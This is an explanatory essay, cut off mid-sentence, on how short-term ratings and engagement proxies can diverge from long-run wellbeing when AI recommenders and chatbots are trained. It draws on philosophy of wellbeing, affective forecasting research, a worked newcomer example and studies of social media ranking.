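# Short-term and long-term preferences when AI is optimised for human wellbeing

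## Momentary wellbeing, long-run wellbeing and the objective given to an AI system

Wellbeing, as philosophers use the word, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A growing range of AI systems affects it. Recommender systems choose the next video or post a user sees, chatbots answer questions about marriages and careers, and companion apps sell conversation. Engineers must give such a system an *objective*, the quantity that training maximises. If they want the system to improve people's lives, they need some measure of a life going better, and they must decide how long to wait before measuring.

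Feelings in the moment are an unreliable guide to how a person's life goes over the years. *Momentary wellbeing* is how good or bad a person feels at a given time, which researchers measure with ratings made at that time. *Long-run wellbeing* is how well the person's life goes over months or years, on whichever account of wellbeing one accepts. Someone new to a city may dread an evening out and still be better off a year later for having gone. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for chatbots built around their users' long-term good, gives the example of an athlete whose training hurts and who is proud of it. It contrasts the athlete with a person who enjoys scrolling through social media over a snack and knows that it does them no good.

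### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows the standard division into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, which treat time quite differently.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its simplest form, judged a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Long-run wellbeing is then the sum of momentary wellbeing, and a pleasant hour counts the same at twenty as at seventy. Tonight's pleasure can still be a mistake, but only if it reduces later pleasure by more. Oddly, this implies that an oyster with one faint, steady pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a human with eighty rich years. Some people accept this, but many others take it as a sign that something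 besides pleasant time matters.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine" supports the same conclusion. The machine would give its users any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives, and they wouldn't know they were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in the fulfilment of a person's desires. They would explain the mistake by saying that the person wanted to write a novel, and on the machine they only have the experience of writing one.

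But desires change over a lifetime, so a desire theorist has to decide which ones count. If only present desires count, a furious teenager's wish to harm himself to spite his mother helps determine what is good for him. Counting every desire satisfied over a whole life faces a different problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates with an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes every morning with a strong craving for it and suffers badly if they go without. The supply is free and will never run out. Starting would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life, yet it is hard to see any reason to start. The case matters for product design because, if every satisfied desire counts, a supplier who creates a craving and then reliably satisfies it has improved the customer's life.

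One repair is to give priority to *global* desires, those about the shape of one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer not to become addicts. This can still give the wrong answer for an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He wants to remain a monk, but he has no idea what cooking or gardening outside the monastery would be like, and he might be better off doing one of those. Some theorists therefore count the desires a person would have with full information. However, on a strict desire theory, people do not benefit from getting something they would want if they knew more but do not actually want.

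Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people regardless of whether they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. The theory sets no rule about time, but these goods build up slowly, so a measurement made after ten minutes will mostly miss them. Critics find the view elitist. Some defenders respond by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it, and others add autonomy to the list. *Paternalism*, which means overriding what a person now wants for their own good, needs a separate defence beyond a theory of what is good for people.

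Some philosophers think order also matters, so that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total wellbeing. Anyone who judges a life only by adding up the wellbeing in each moment has to reject this view.

*We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient by writers from the AI field, acknowledges that there is no consensus definition of wellbeing, but points to close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotional experiences as things that most accounts would welcome. A designer can start from this list, but it helps less when the items on it conflict. For example, a comfortable evening now may come at the expense of a future friendship.

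### Experience and memory

If a designer chooses how people feel as the objective, it still matters whether people are asked during the experience or afterwards. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls the pleasure or distress of the moment *instant utility* and the later verdict on a whole episode *remembered utility*. In one experiment it describes, 32 people each held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the experimenter, without telling them, let the water warm to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 per cent picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and 30 seconds more. Among 37 new participants, the figure was 65 per cent.

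Kahneman and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end. The episode's duration hardly affects the judgment. Colonoscopies at a Toronto hospital took 23 minutes on average and varied a good deal in length, but the correlation between their length and the patient's later overall rating was 0.03.

Against this they set a standard of *total utility*. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the episode lasts until time T, then

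total utility = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero when the experience is neutral. Extra pain can never improve the total, so the long trial is the worse one. The order of the moments drops out of the formula. So does their date, and pain next year therefore weighs as much as pain today. The derivation assumes that the worth of one stretch of experience does not depend on what comes before or after it, except in so far as the ratings already reflect this.

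Kahneman and colleagues apply the formula only where someone has separately judged that pleasure and pain are the right things to measure. Read's *Back to Kahneman* proposes two conditions for that judgement. The ratings must capture everything relevant in the experience, and the episode must be independent of others a person might combine it with. A minute in cold water plausibly meets both conditions, but a year in a new job fails the second because it changes what the following years are like.

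How people remember an experience may also affect their later choices. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The added minute was mildly uncomfortable, yet these patients remembered the procedure as less bad. The researchers wanted to know whether a milder memory could make people more willing to return for further examinations, in which case a little more discomfort might benefit a patient's health. When users rate a session with an AI system at its end, they are also rating it from memory. If the pattern from these short, unpleasant episodes carries over, the last few minutes will heavily influence the rating.

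### Kinds of preference

Many AI systems do not measure feelings and rely on preferences instead, although there is dispute about whether preferences are the right target. A *preference* is a person's ranking of options at a particular time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish several kinds in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A *revealed* preference is inferred from what a person chooses, as when a music service infers preferences from listening history. A *stated* preference is what the person says when asked.

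Both people's behaviour and their answers to questions can mislead. A man who finishes a packet of biscuits may love biscuits or may be bad at stopping, and an observer cannot tell which from his behaviour alone without assuming something about how rational he is. People may also answer questions dishonestly or be swayed by the wording. Franklin and colleagues report that platforms have largely abandoned recommenders that draw on users' own ratings, because they predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to abandon them if the aim is to benefit users rather than to predict their behaviour.

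An *informed* preference is one that a person would have after thinking carefully, in a calm mood and with the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what a person's informed preferences would be. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Many people also want their long-term aims to take priority over passing desires. Meta-preferences look promising for AI because they let the person set the balance between now and later. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also observe that some people feel their true wants show in the emotional parts of life, so ranking calm reflection above impulse is not a neutral choice for a designer.

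### Four explanations of one changed choice

Evidence about preferences becomes harder to interpret once choices change. *Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, uses the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. If she values a place at 20, an unsuccessful application at −10 and not applying at 0, then with a 40 per cent chance of success, applying has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she plans to apply. When the deadline comes, she does not apply, and there are at least four possible explanations.

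She may have *new information*. If she learns that her chance is really 30 per cent, the sum becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, but what she wants has not changed. Strohmaier and Messerli give the similar example of a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she hears which one has won.

Or she has undergone *preference change*, a change in how she ranks the same outcomes. Suppose she has lost interest in study, so a place is now worth only 10 to her. At the old odds the sum is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and again she stays away. A preference change caused by an AI system's own actions is an *induced preference change*. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is explained by information, prices and income. Strohmaier and Messerli think that basic preferences do sometimes change.

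*Impatience* could produce the same record. Months ahead, the effort and the reward were both distant, but on the last evening the effort is immediate and the reward is still a year off. Economists usually model impatience by dividing a future value by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is a fixed discount rate and t is the delay. With a fixed rate, a choice cannot reverse merely because the date gets closer. Real people don't always discount this way. The Stanford entry on preferences describes someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If their attitude to delay stays the same, they will presumably take the single apple when day 50 arrives, and an observer will see a change of mind.

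The last possibility is a *wrong forecast* of her own feelings. Kahneman and colleagues cite two experiments in which people had the same food or music repeatedly for a week and could not predict how their liking for it would change. They suggest that people often judge a long-lasting state by imagining the transition into it. An applicant who imagines only a lonely first week at university makes this error, even if she has every fact about the university right.

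A system that sees only that she didn't apply cannot tell which of these explanations is right, and each calls for different help. Accurate odds would correct bad information, a reminder she had asked for in advance might help her overcome impatience, and accounts from current students might improve her forecast. If her preferences have changed, there is nothing to correct, and a system that mistakes the change for impatience will keep pressing her towards something she no longer wants.

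### Objective, proxy and horizon

To train an AI system to promote wellbeing, engineers write or learn a *reward function*, a rule that scores each action and its result. Training raises the total score. Nobody can write wellbeing down as a formula, so the score is based on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for satisfaction. The choice of proxy depends heavily on what is easy to measure. As The Gradient's essay notes, time on a site is simple to count, while a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship is hard to measure, especially from inside a single app. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps over which the consequences of an action count. If rₖ is the score at step k, the system learns to raise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, which leaves out anything that happens after step H.

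Developers train most chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, typically learns from these comparisons to score new replies by how likely people are to favour them. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies. The proxy for wellbeing is a rater's approval, usually of one reply or one conversation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them, and society, over time.

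An objective can use a poor proxy for wellbeing, too short a time horizon, or both. A video service that maximises viewing over a whole year has a long horizon but still uses viewing as its proxy. A system that measures its user's mood perfectly might count only that day's mood. Lengthening the horizon is also difficult. Anderson and colleagues describe a credit-assignment problem: results such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal arrive late and are hard to observe, and it is hard to tell which of many conversations produced them. Training therefore tends to rely on signals that are plentiful and quick.

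Designing any system to improve a person's life raises two philosophical questions. The first is what period should count. The philosopher John Rawls held that reason requires "an impartial concern for all parts of our life", which rules out favouring the present just because it is the present. Parfit doubted that a person at thirty and at seventy are one self in the way this requires. He described a life as a succession of overlapping selves, so discounting one's own distant future might be no less rational than discounting a stranger's. A person can also rank the same lives differently at different ages, so the second question is whether a system acting for them should follow the earlier self's ranking or the later self's. This question remains even if Rawls is right and every year counts equally.

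## Social activity after moving to a new city

A newcomer deciding whether to go out tonight weighs an uncomfortable evening against the chance of making friends. An app that suggests plans and learns from the user's ratings has to make the same trade-off for the user. Researchers have measured several parts of this trade-off separately.

### How newcomers spend their days

Hendriks, Ludwigs and Veenhoven, in *Why are locals happier than internal migrants?*, followed 150 people aged 17 to 30 in the Düsseldorf area for two weeks in November 2013. They classed the 41 who had moved more than 100 kilometres as internal migrants and the other 109 as locals. Half of the migrants had arrived without knowing anyone there. A phone app prompted participants six times a day to report how they felt, what they were doing, where they were and who was with them. Each morning they also answered the same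 questions about the previous day in a diary. They had also filled in a questionnaire about their lives as a whole.

When asked how happy they were overall, the migrants averaged 5.96 out of 10 and the locals 6.56, after adjustment for age, income, health, personality and other differences. In the momentary reports, the gap was about a third as large (6.32 against 6.53) and could easily be due to chance. A system that collected only momentary ratings would have missed most of the difference.

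The migrants spent about four hours a day with friends, slightly more than the locals, and almost the same total time on social leisure. But they spent only 5 minutes a day at drinks and parties, compared with 19 for the locals, and 32 minutes on active leisure such as exercise and hobbies, compared with 55. They spent 39 minutes on the computer, about twice as long as the locals. They also enjoyed time with friends less, rating it 6.82 in the diaries, compared with 7.28 for the locals. The prompted reports showed a similar gap.

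Hendriks and colleagues suggest that locals have had years to choose their friends, while migrants choose from a smaller pool, have weaker ties and may compare new friends with old ones. Moving is also stressful, and exercise and parties take effort, so a tired newcomer may do less of what would cheer them up and then have even less energy for it. When the researchers controlled for time use and for feelings with friends and at meals, the migrants' shortfall in overall happiness fell from 0.64 points to 0.31, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

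This fits their explanation, but it does not show that going out more would have closed the gap. Unhappy people may go out less and enjoy their friends less wherever they live. The sample was small and mostly female, and the researchers had no measurements from before the move. On average, the migrants rated drinks and parties higher than television in their diaries (7.96 versus 7.18). But they had presumably chosen most of those parties, so the rating is a poor guide to how a reluctant newcomer would feel.

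### Wellbeing before and after a move

Panel studies, which interview the same people year after year, can compare people before and after a move. *Migration, social stratification and dynamic effects on subjective well being* (Erlinghagen, Kern and Stein, 2020) used a German panel with 10,072 movers and 22,031 people who did not move. Movers' life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.25 points above its earlier level in the year of the move and still 0.17 points above it five to ten years later. In the same model, unemployment was associated with a drop of 0.58 points.

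British data look less encouraging. In *Does migration make you happy?*, Nowok, van Ham and colleagues (2013) found that satisfaction fell by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale in the three years before a move, then returned to roughly its old level and stayed there. They suggest that people often move to escape something stressful, such as the end of a relationship, and that moving restores their earlier satisfaction without raising it further.

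The findings may differ partly because the studies used different methods. Erlinghagen and colleagues included in their main model people who never moved, to help separate the effect of moving from that of ageing. When they included only movers, as the British researchers appear to have done, the gain faded within about four years.

Neither study found that moving makes people much less satisfied on average in the long run. This is compatible with the Düsseldorf gap, because movers can be as happy as they were before the move and still be less happy than their new neighbours. Some of the gap may also predate the move. In the British panel, movers were slightly less satisfied than stayers when Nowok and colleagues averaged all the years before and after moving.

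These averages are weak evidence of how newcomers to a city spend their evenings. Half of the British moves covered less than 3.2 kilometres, so many movers probably kept their friends. Long-distance movers did no worse in either country, which is somewhat reassuring, but an annual interview can easily miss two months of loneliness.

### How long it takes to make a friend

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, asked 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months how close they had become to someone they had met since, and how many hours they had spent together. He also surveyed 112 first-year students three times, asking each about two new acquaintances. According to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?*, he combined the studies to estimate that it takes 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends.

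Simply Psychology's *How many hours does it take to make a friend?* reports that relocated adults needed to spend about 94 hours with an acquaintance before the two were more likely than not to be casual friends, compared with 43 hours for students. At three hours an evening, that is about 31 evenings for an adult and 14 for a student.

How people spend time together also matters. Hours spent together at work or in class predicted less closeness, while leisure time predicted more. Hall, quoted by the wellness site mindbodygreen, described participants who had spent more than 400 hours with a colleague and still called them an acquaintance. Among the students, joking, catching up and serious conversation were associated with growing closeness, while small talk about sport or television was associated with declining closeness. A system that only counted evenings out would therefore be using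 a weak proxy for friendship.

Spending the number of hours Hall reports with someone will not necessarily produce a friendship. People spend more time with those they already like, so closeness leads to more hours together as well as resulting from them. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship* notes that pairs who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in over nine weeks. They may have needed more time, or they may have found that they didn't get on. The adults were also recalling their hours, and may have included time spent together after they had become friends. Most importantly for a newcomer, Hall studied only relationships that lasted, so his figures do not measure how often people spend 50 hours together without becoming friends.

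### Predicting how it will feel

Newcomers have to choose before they know what the later evenings will be like. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, review evidence that people usually know whether an event will be pleasant but overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert call this the *impact bias*. In one study, students predicted that they would be much happier a year later if a lottery gave them a desirable dormitory than if it gave them an undesirable one. A year later, the two groups were almost equally happy.

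People overestimate how much an event will affect them partly because they focus on it and forget what else will be going on. A newcomer imagining a party may picture standing alone with a drink, and leave out the deadline and the phone call from home that will occupy them the next day. Football fans made more moderate predictions about how a win or a loss would affect them after researchers asked them to think about other upcoming events. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will explain a setback to themselves and get over it. An awkward evening will therefore probably hurt less, and for less time, than the newcomer fears.

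*Projection bias* is the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In Wilson and Gilbert's example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Similarly, a newcomer who dreads tonight's party may expect to dread the thirtieth evening out as much as the first.

These errors can also lead people to socialise too much. Someone who overestimates how happy a circle of friends will make them may put up with too many bad evenings to get one. People easily overlook *hedonic adaptation*, the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change, in good events as well as bad. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) found that people were more satisfied with life after moving into a home they had bought, but overestimated how much of the gain would last. *(Mis-)Predicted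 Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Stutzer and Odermatt, 2017) compared people's forecasts soon after a major event with their actual life satisfaction five years later. Unforeseen adaptation seemed to explain at least part of the error after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage.

The University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019), a press release about the same work, states that people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. If so, the benefit of new friends should outlast that of a nicer flat, and loneliness should fade slowly. But this is a broad generalisation, and the life events in the study did not include moving to a new city.

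Adaptation could also distort users' ratings of an app. Wilson and Gilbert report that people who do not notice their own coping sometimes credit an outside agent for it. A newcomer who would have settled in anyway might credit the app and rate it too highly.

### An invented example: ten bad evenings

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman has just moved to a city and can spend each evening at home or out. She gives an evening at home a rating of 5. She gives each of her first ten evenings out a 2, because she knows nobody yet, and each later one an 8.

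If she goes out on all of the next n evenings, where n is more than ten, her ratings add up to

10 × 2 + 8(n − 10) = 8n − 60.

Staying in gives a total of 5n over n evenings. The totals are equal at 20 evenings, and going out gives a higher total over any longer period. Over 30 evenings, going out gives 180 and staying in gives 150. If she were leaving the city after a fortnight, staying in would be the better choice.

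Discounting can change the answer as well. Suppose she plans to stay indefinitely, and each evening counts δ times as much as the one before it, where δ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. Going out costs her 3 points on each of the first ten evenings and gains her 3 on every later one. The first ten evenings have a combined weight of (1 − δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ), and all the later ones have a combined weight of δ¹⁰/(1 − δ). The net gain from going out is therefore

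3(2δ¹⁰ − 1)/(1 − δ),

which is positive only if δ¹⁰ is more than one half, or δ is above about 0.933. Anyone below that is extremely impatient. Even if she went out only once a week, and the factor applied per week, a day one year away would have less than 3 per cent of the weight of today. Ordinary impatience would not justify staying in, but a system with a horizon of a week would still recommend it.

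The outings may never improve. Suppose they improve with probability p, and that she goes back to staying in after ten outings if they don't. She risks losing 30 points for a chance of gaining 3 an evening, so going out leaves her better off on average only over more than 10 + 10/p evenings. That is 30 evenings if p is 1/2, and 50 if p is 1/4. The value of p cannot be estimated from Hall's figures, because he did not follow the friendships that failed.

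### Why nightly ratings lead to staying in

She now gets an app that keeps an average rating for each option. It suggests each one once, then whichever has the higher average. After two evenings the averages are 5 for staying in and 2 for going out, so the app suggests staying in from then on. If she follows its suggestions, it never records an 8.

All her ratings were accurate. The app goes wrong because it treats the value of an evening out as fixed, when it depends on how many outings she has already had.

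Engineers often make such systems try the less favoured option occasionally. If the app suggests going out on one evening in ten, the ten bad outings take about 100 evenings. The scores of 2 from those outings keep the average below 5 until she has been out twenty times, which takes about 200 evenings. In real life, her outings might never improve at this pace. With one three-hour outing every ten days, she would spend at most about 19 hours with any one person in nine weeks. Hall's students who spent so little time together generally remained acquaintances.

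A longer horizon helps only if the app can predict what happens after the tenth outing. It could learn this from other newcomers, but those who kept going out were probably the ones whose evenings were improving, so their records alone would make the odds of improvement look better than they are. The app would also need data on the people who gave up.

### When she settles in

Suppose the outings are meet-ups for newcomers and she keeps going. After forty of them she has friends, and would now rate another meet-up at only 4. Hall describes time with others as an investment in "satiating long-term belongingness needs", and people may pursue a need less once they have satisfied it.

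Her options may explain some of the change, because a Thursday meet-up now competes with dinner with friends. But if she would once have chosen the meet-up over a quiet evening at home and now prefers the evening at home, her preferences have changed too, and the app's early data have become misleading. Her forty ratings, ten 2s and thirty 8s, average 6.5. She would have to rate sixty more meet-ups at 4 to bring the average down to the 5 she gives an evening at home. Giving recent ratings more weight would shorten the delay, but it would not have helped in her first week, when she had not yet had any good evenings to rate.

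### When she gets used to staying in

Suppose instead that she follows the app's early advice and stays in. She learns to cook, reads long novels and loses the habit of talking to strangers. A year later she rates an evening in at 8 and an outing at 1.

| | Evening in | Evening out |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 5 | 2 |
| After ten or more evenings out | 5 | 8 |
| After a year of staying in | 8 | 1 |

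Whether she goes out or stays in, she ends up rating her usual evening at 8 and preferring it to the alternative. Her approval is weak evidence that the app advised her well, because she would have approved of the opposite advice too. If she stayed in because the app suggested it, the app helped create the preference it now satisfies.

Adding up the ratings doesn't settle the matter satisfactorily either. If her rating for evenings in rises from 5 to 8 after m evenings, staying in gives a long-run total of 8n − 3m, compared with 8n − 60 for going out. Staying in has the higher total only if she gets used to it in fewer than 20 evenings. The choice between a life with friends and a life mostly alone would then depend on which she adapts to faster, and that seems a poor reason to choose either.

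The two 8s may not mean the same thing. After a year with little company, the homebody may give an 8 to an evening she would once have called a 5. Wilson and Gilbert report that people make the best of decisions they cannot easily reverse, largely without noticing. But this casts doubt on the ratings from both paths, because a woman who has sat through ten miserable evenings also has a motive to decide that they were worth it. The claim that people adapt slowly to social circumstances is a better reason to doubt the homebody's 8. It suggests that few isolated people would come to rate their evenings so highly, though it doesn't show that this woman is mistaken about hers.

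### A person who is content alone

Some people would have given ratings of 8 and 1 before they moved. Nightly ratings don't show whether a woman has always liked her own company, gave up on socialising after a bad first week, or now spends her evenings talking to a chatbot.

If only the ratings matter, encouraging her to go out would have been worthwhile in her first month but would be a mistake a year later. Her evenings in now rate 8, so ten outings rated 1 would total 70 points less than ten evenings at home. Even if every later outing rated 8, she would never make up the difference, because those outings would only match her evenings in.

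A hedonist would accept her solitude unless it was likely to make her unhappy later, for instance if she fell ill and had nobody to call. A desire theorist who gives priority to global desires would ask whether she hopes to have close friends at some point in her life. On an objective list theory, she may be missing something valuable even if she never minds, though that alone would not entitle an app to override her.

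The app should ask her how happy she is with her life overall, as well as how last night went. In Düsseldorf, the migrants' shortfall was much clearer in their overall happiness than in their reports of how they felt in the moment, so a person can rate most evenings well and still feel that her life lacks something. If she is happy with her life as it is, the app should stop suggesting parties. It might ask again after a large change, such as the end of a relationship, but otherwise leave the matter to her.

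She might instead reply that she would like friends but dreads the evenings it takes to make them. The app can then tell her that the first few outings may be a poor guide to later ones, and suggest a trial with a fixed end. A ten-week class would suit this better than a series of one-off events because she would keep meeting the same people. Paying in advance might also help, since Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they cannot undo, although their example is a sweater from a shop that does not accept returns. After the ten weeks, she can use her own experience of the evenings to decide whether to continue.

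## Social media feeds trained on clicks and watch time

The newcomer's app at least collected feedback on how each evening had gone, which social media platforms rarely do. Most platforms rank posts and videos by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching, and treat those actions as evidence of what people want.

### How behaviour becomes a ranking score

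When someone opens a feed, the system collects candidate posts and estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each one. It multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top, and the order depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a comment 10. A recipe with a 30 per cent chance of a click and a 2 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A political post with chances of 10 and 6 per cent scores 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, so it comes first. If engineers cut the weight on comments to 2, the recipe scores 0.34 and the political post 0.22, so the recipe comes first. In 2021, Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

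That example comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), in which Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They explain that real formulas often have hundreds more terms, and that "maximising engagement" can refer to how the formula scores each post, how engineers decide whether to keep a change to the formula, typically through an experiment lasting a week or two, or what the company as a whole is aiming for, such as more daily users or more revenue.

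Ranking by engagement keeps people on the site longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. It is less clear whether the extra time benefits users.

### YouTube's changing proxies

YouTube has replaced or supplemented its proxy several times. In its early days it recommended the most popular videos to everybody. It later personalised its recommendations and relied heavily on clicks, but a click shows only that the title and thumbnail looked promising, so videos that disappointed viewers still counted as successes. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show somebody in a bedroom talking about the match.

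In 2012 YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks, so that twenty minutes of highlights would count for more than a few seconds of commentary. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues say the change increased retention in the long term, but the YouTube post they cite mentions only the fall in views.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, and YouTube's post gives the example of late nights spent on random videos. The company therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so it trained a model to predict their ratings. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 YouTube also had two new company metrics, total time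 on the site and "quality watch time".

Viewer satisfaction was also an incomplete measure, because a viewer may be delighted by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube now has human evaluators judge whether videos are accurate and whether they could be harmful, and trains a classifier on their judgements. It demotes what it calls borderline content, even if viewers are satisfied with it.

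The company also had to wait longer for results. When it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. More recently, *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a YouTube test of recommendations that took account of whether a viewer wanted something new or familiar. The team ran the test for a period the company considers long term.

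In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described the platform's aim as long-term user value, judged by whether people return and feel they got value from it. According to the trade site PPC Land, Beaupré said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and that the weight on each signal varies between people and from moment to moment. The interview contained no data for outsiders to check how well this works.

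### Two selves sharing one user

Even a platform that aimed only to benefit its users could serve them badly if it inferred what they want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

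Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two selves, one reflective and one impulsive. While the reflective self is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each video and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self wants another. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further videos and still gives up *W* for each one. The impulsive self reacts only to the video just watched. With probability *p*, called *moreishness*, that video is so gripping that the next one starts before the reflective self can leave.

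The expected number of videos in a visit, T, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers the ones after that. If S would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user doesn't visit.

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the user wants two videos on average and gains 2 from each.

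| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to maximise visit length will settle on 0.8, where visits are three times as long as at the start and the user gains nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising visit length always leaves the user with no gain when moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary. If the platform raises moreishness slightly past this point, engagement drops from its peak to zero, much as some of the heaviest users of a site suddenly delete their accounts.

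The length of a visit is not enough to tell which kind of change occurred. Suppose the average visit grows from two videos to four. The benefit doubles from 4 to 8 if the videos now hold the user's genuine interest for longer (q = 0.75, p = 0), but halves to 2 if they are merely harder to stop watching (q = 0.5, p = 2/3).

Moreish content isn't always bad, because it is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises with moreishness and equals 3 + 2p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, with a benefit of 5 rather than 4. A platform seeking the longest visits would still raise p to about 0.88, where the user watches nine or ten videos for no net benefit. Engagement can also be misleading when nothing is moreish, because a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching for longer than one short video that answers their question.

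The model counts only benefits to the reflective self. Franklin and colleagues warn that ranking reflection above impulse is not a neutral choice, and their warning applies here too, since some people may be glad they spent an unplanned evening watching videos. Experiments also cast doubt on the model's assumptions that users accurately predict how a visit will go and that using the site doesn't change them.

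### Experiments on leaving Facebook and limiting phone use

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their reported wellbeing rose, whereas it should have fallen if they had been using social media exactly as much as was good for them. They spent less time online and more time on other things, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also became less politically polarised, but knew less about the news, which an objective list theorist might count as a loss.

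After the four weeks, people who had deactivated Facebook still used it much less and valued access to it less. They may have missed it less than they expected, or the break may have weakened a habit and changed what they wanted. In either case, their heavy use beforehand was a poor guide to what Facebook was worth to them. The weeks before an election are probably not typical, though, and a break might improve wellbeing less at a quieter time.

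*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that examined habit and self-control separately. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, which suggests that those who set limits expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

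According to a 2026 summary from the research institute Brookings, about 2,000 American adults took part in 2020. The payments lasted three weeks, and the apps included Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube, along with web browsers. The summary attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction, which here means habit and self-control problems together. Unlike the fall in use, that figure comes from fitting an economic model to the results, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

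The participants also paid too little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. The user in Kleinberg's model stops visiting a site as soon as visits are no longer worthwhile, but real users who underestimate how long they will stay may keep visiting well past that point.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Neither experiment tested the ranking itself. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this by auditing Twitter in February 2023, when its ranking used predictions of ten types of engagement. The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They then saw all the tweets in random order and answered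 questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

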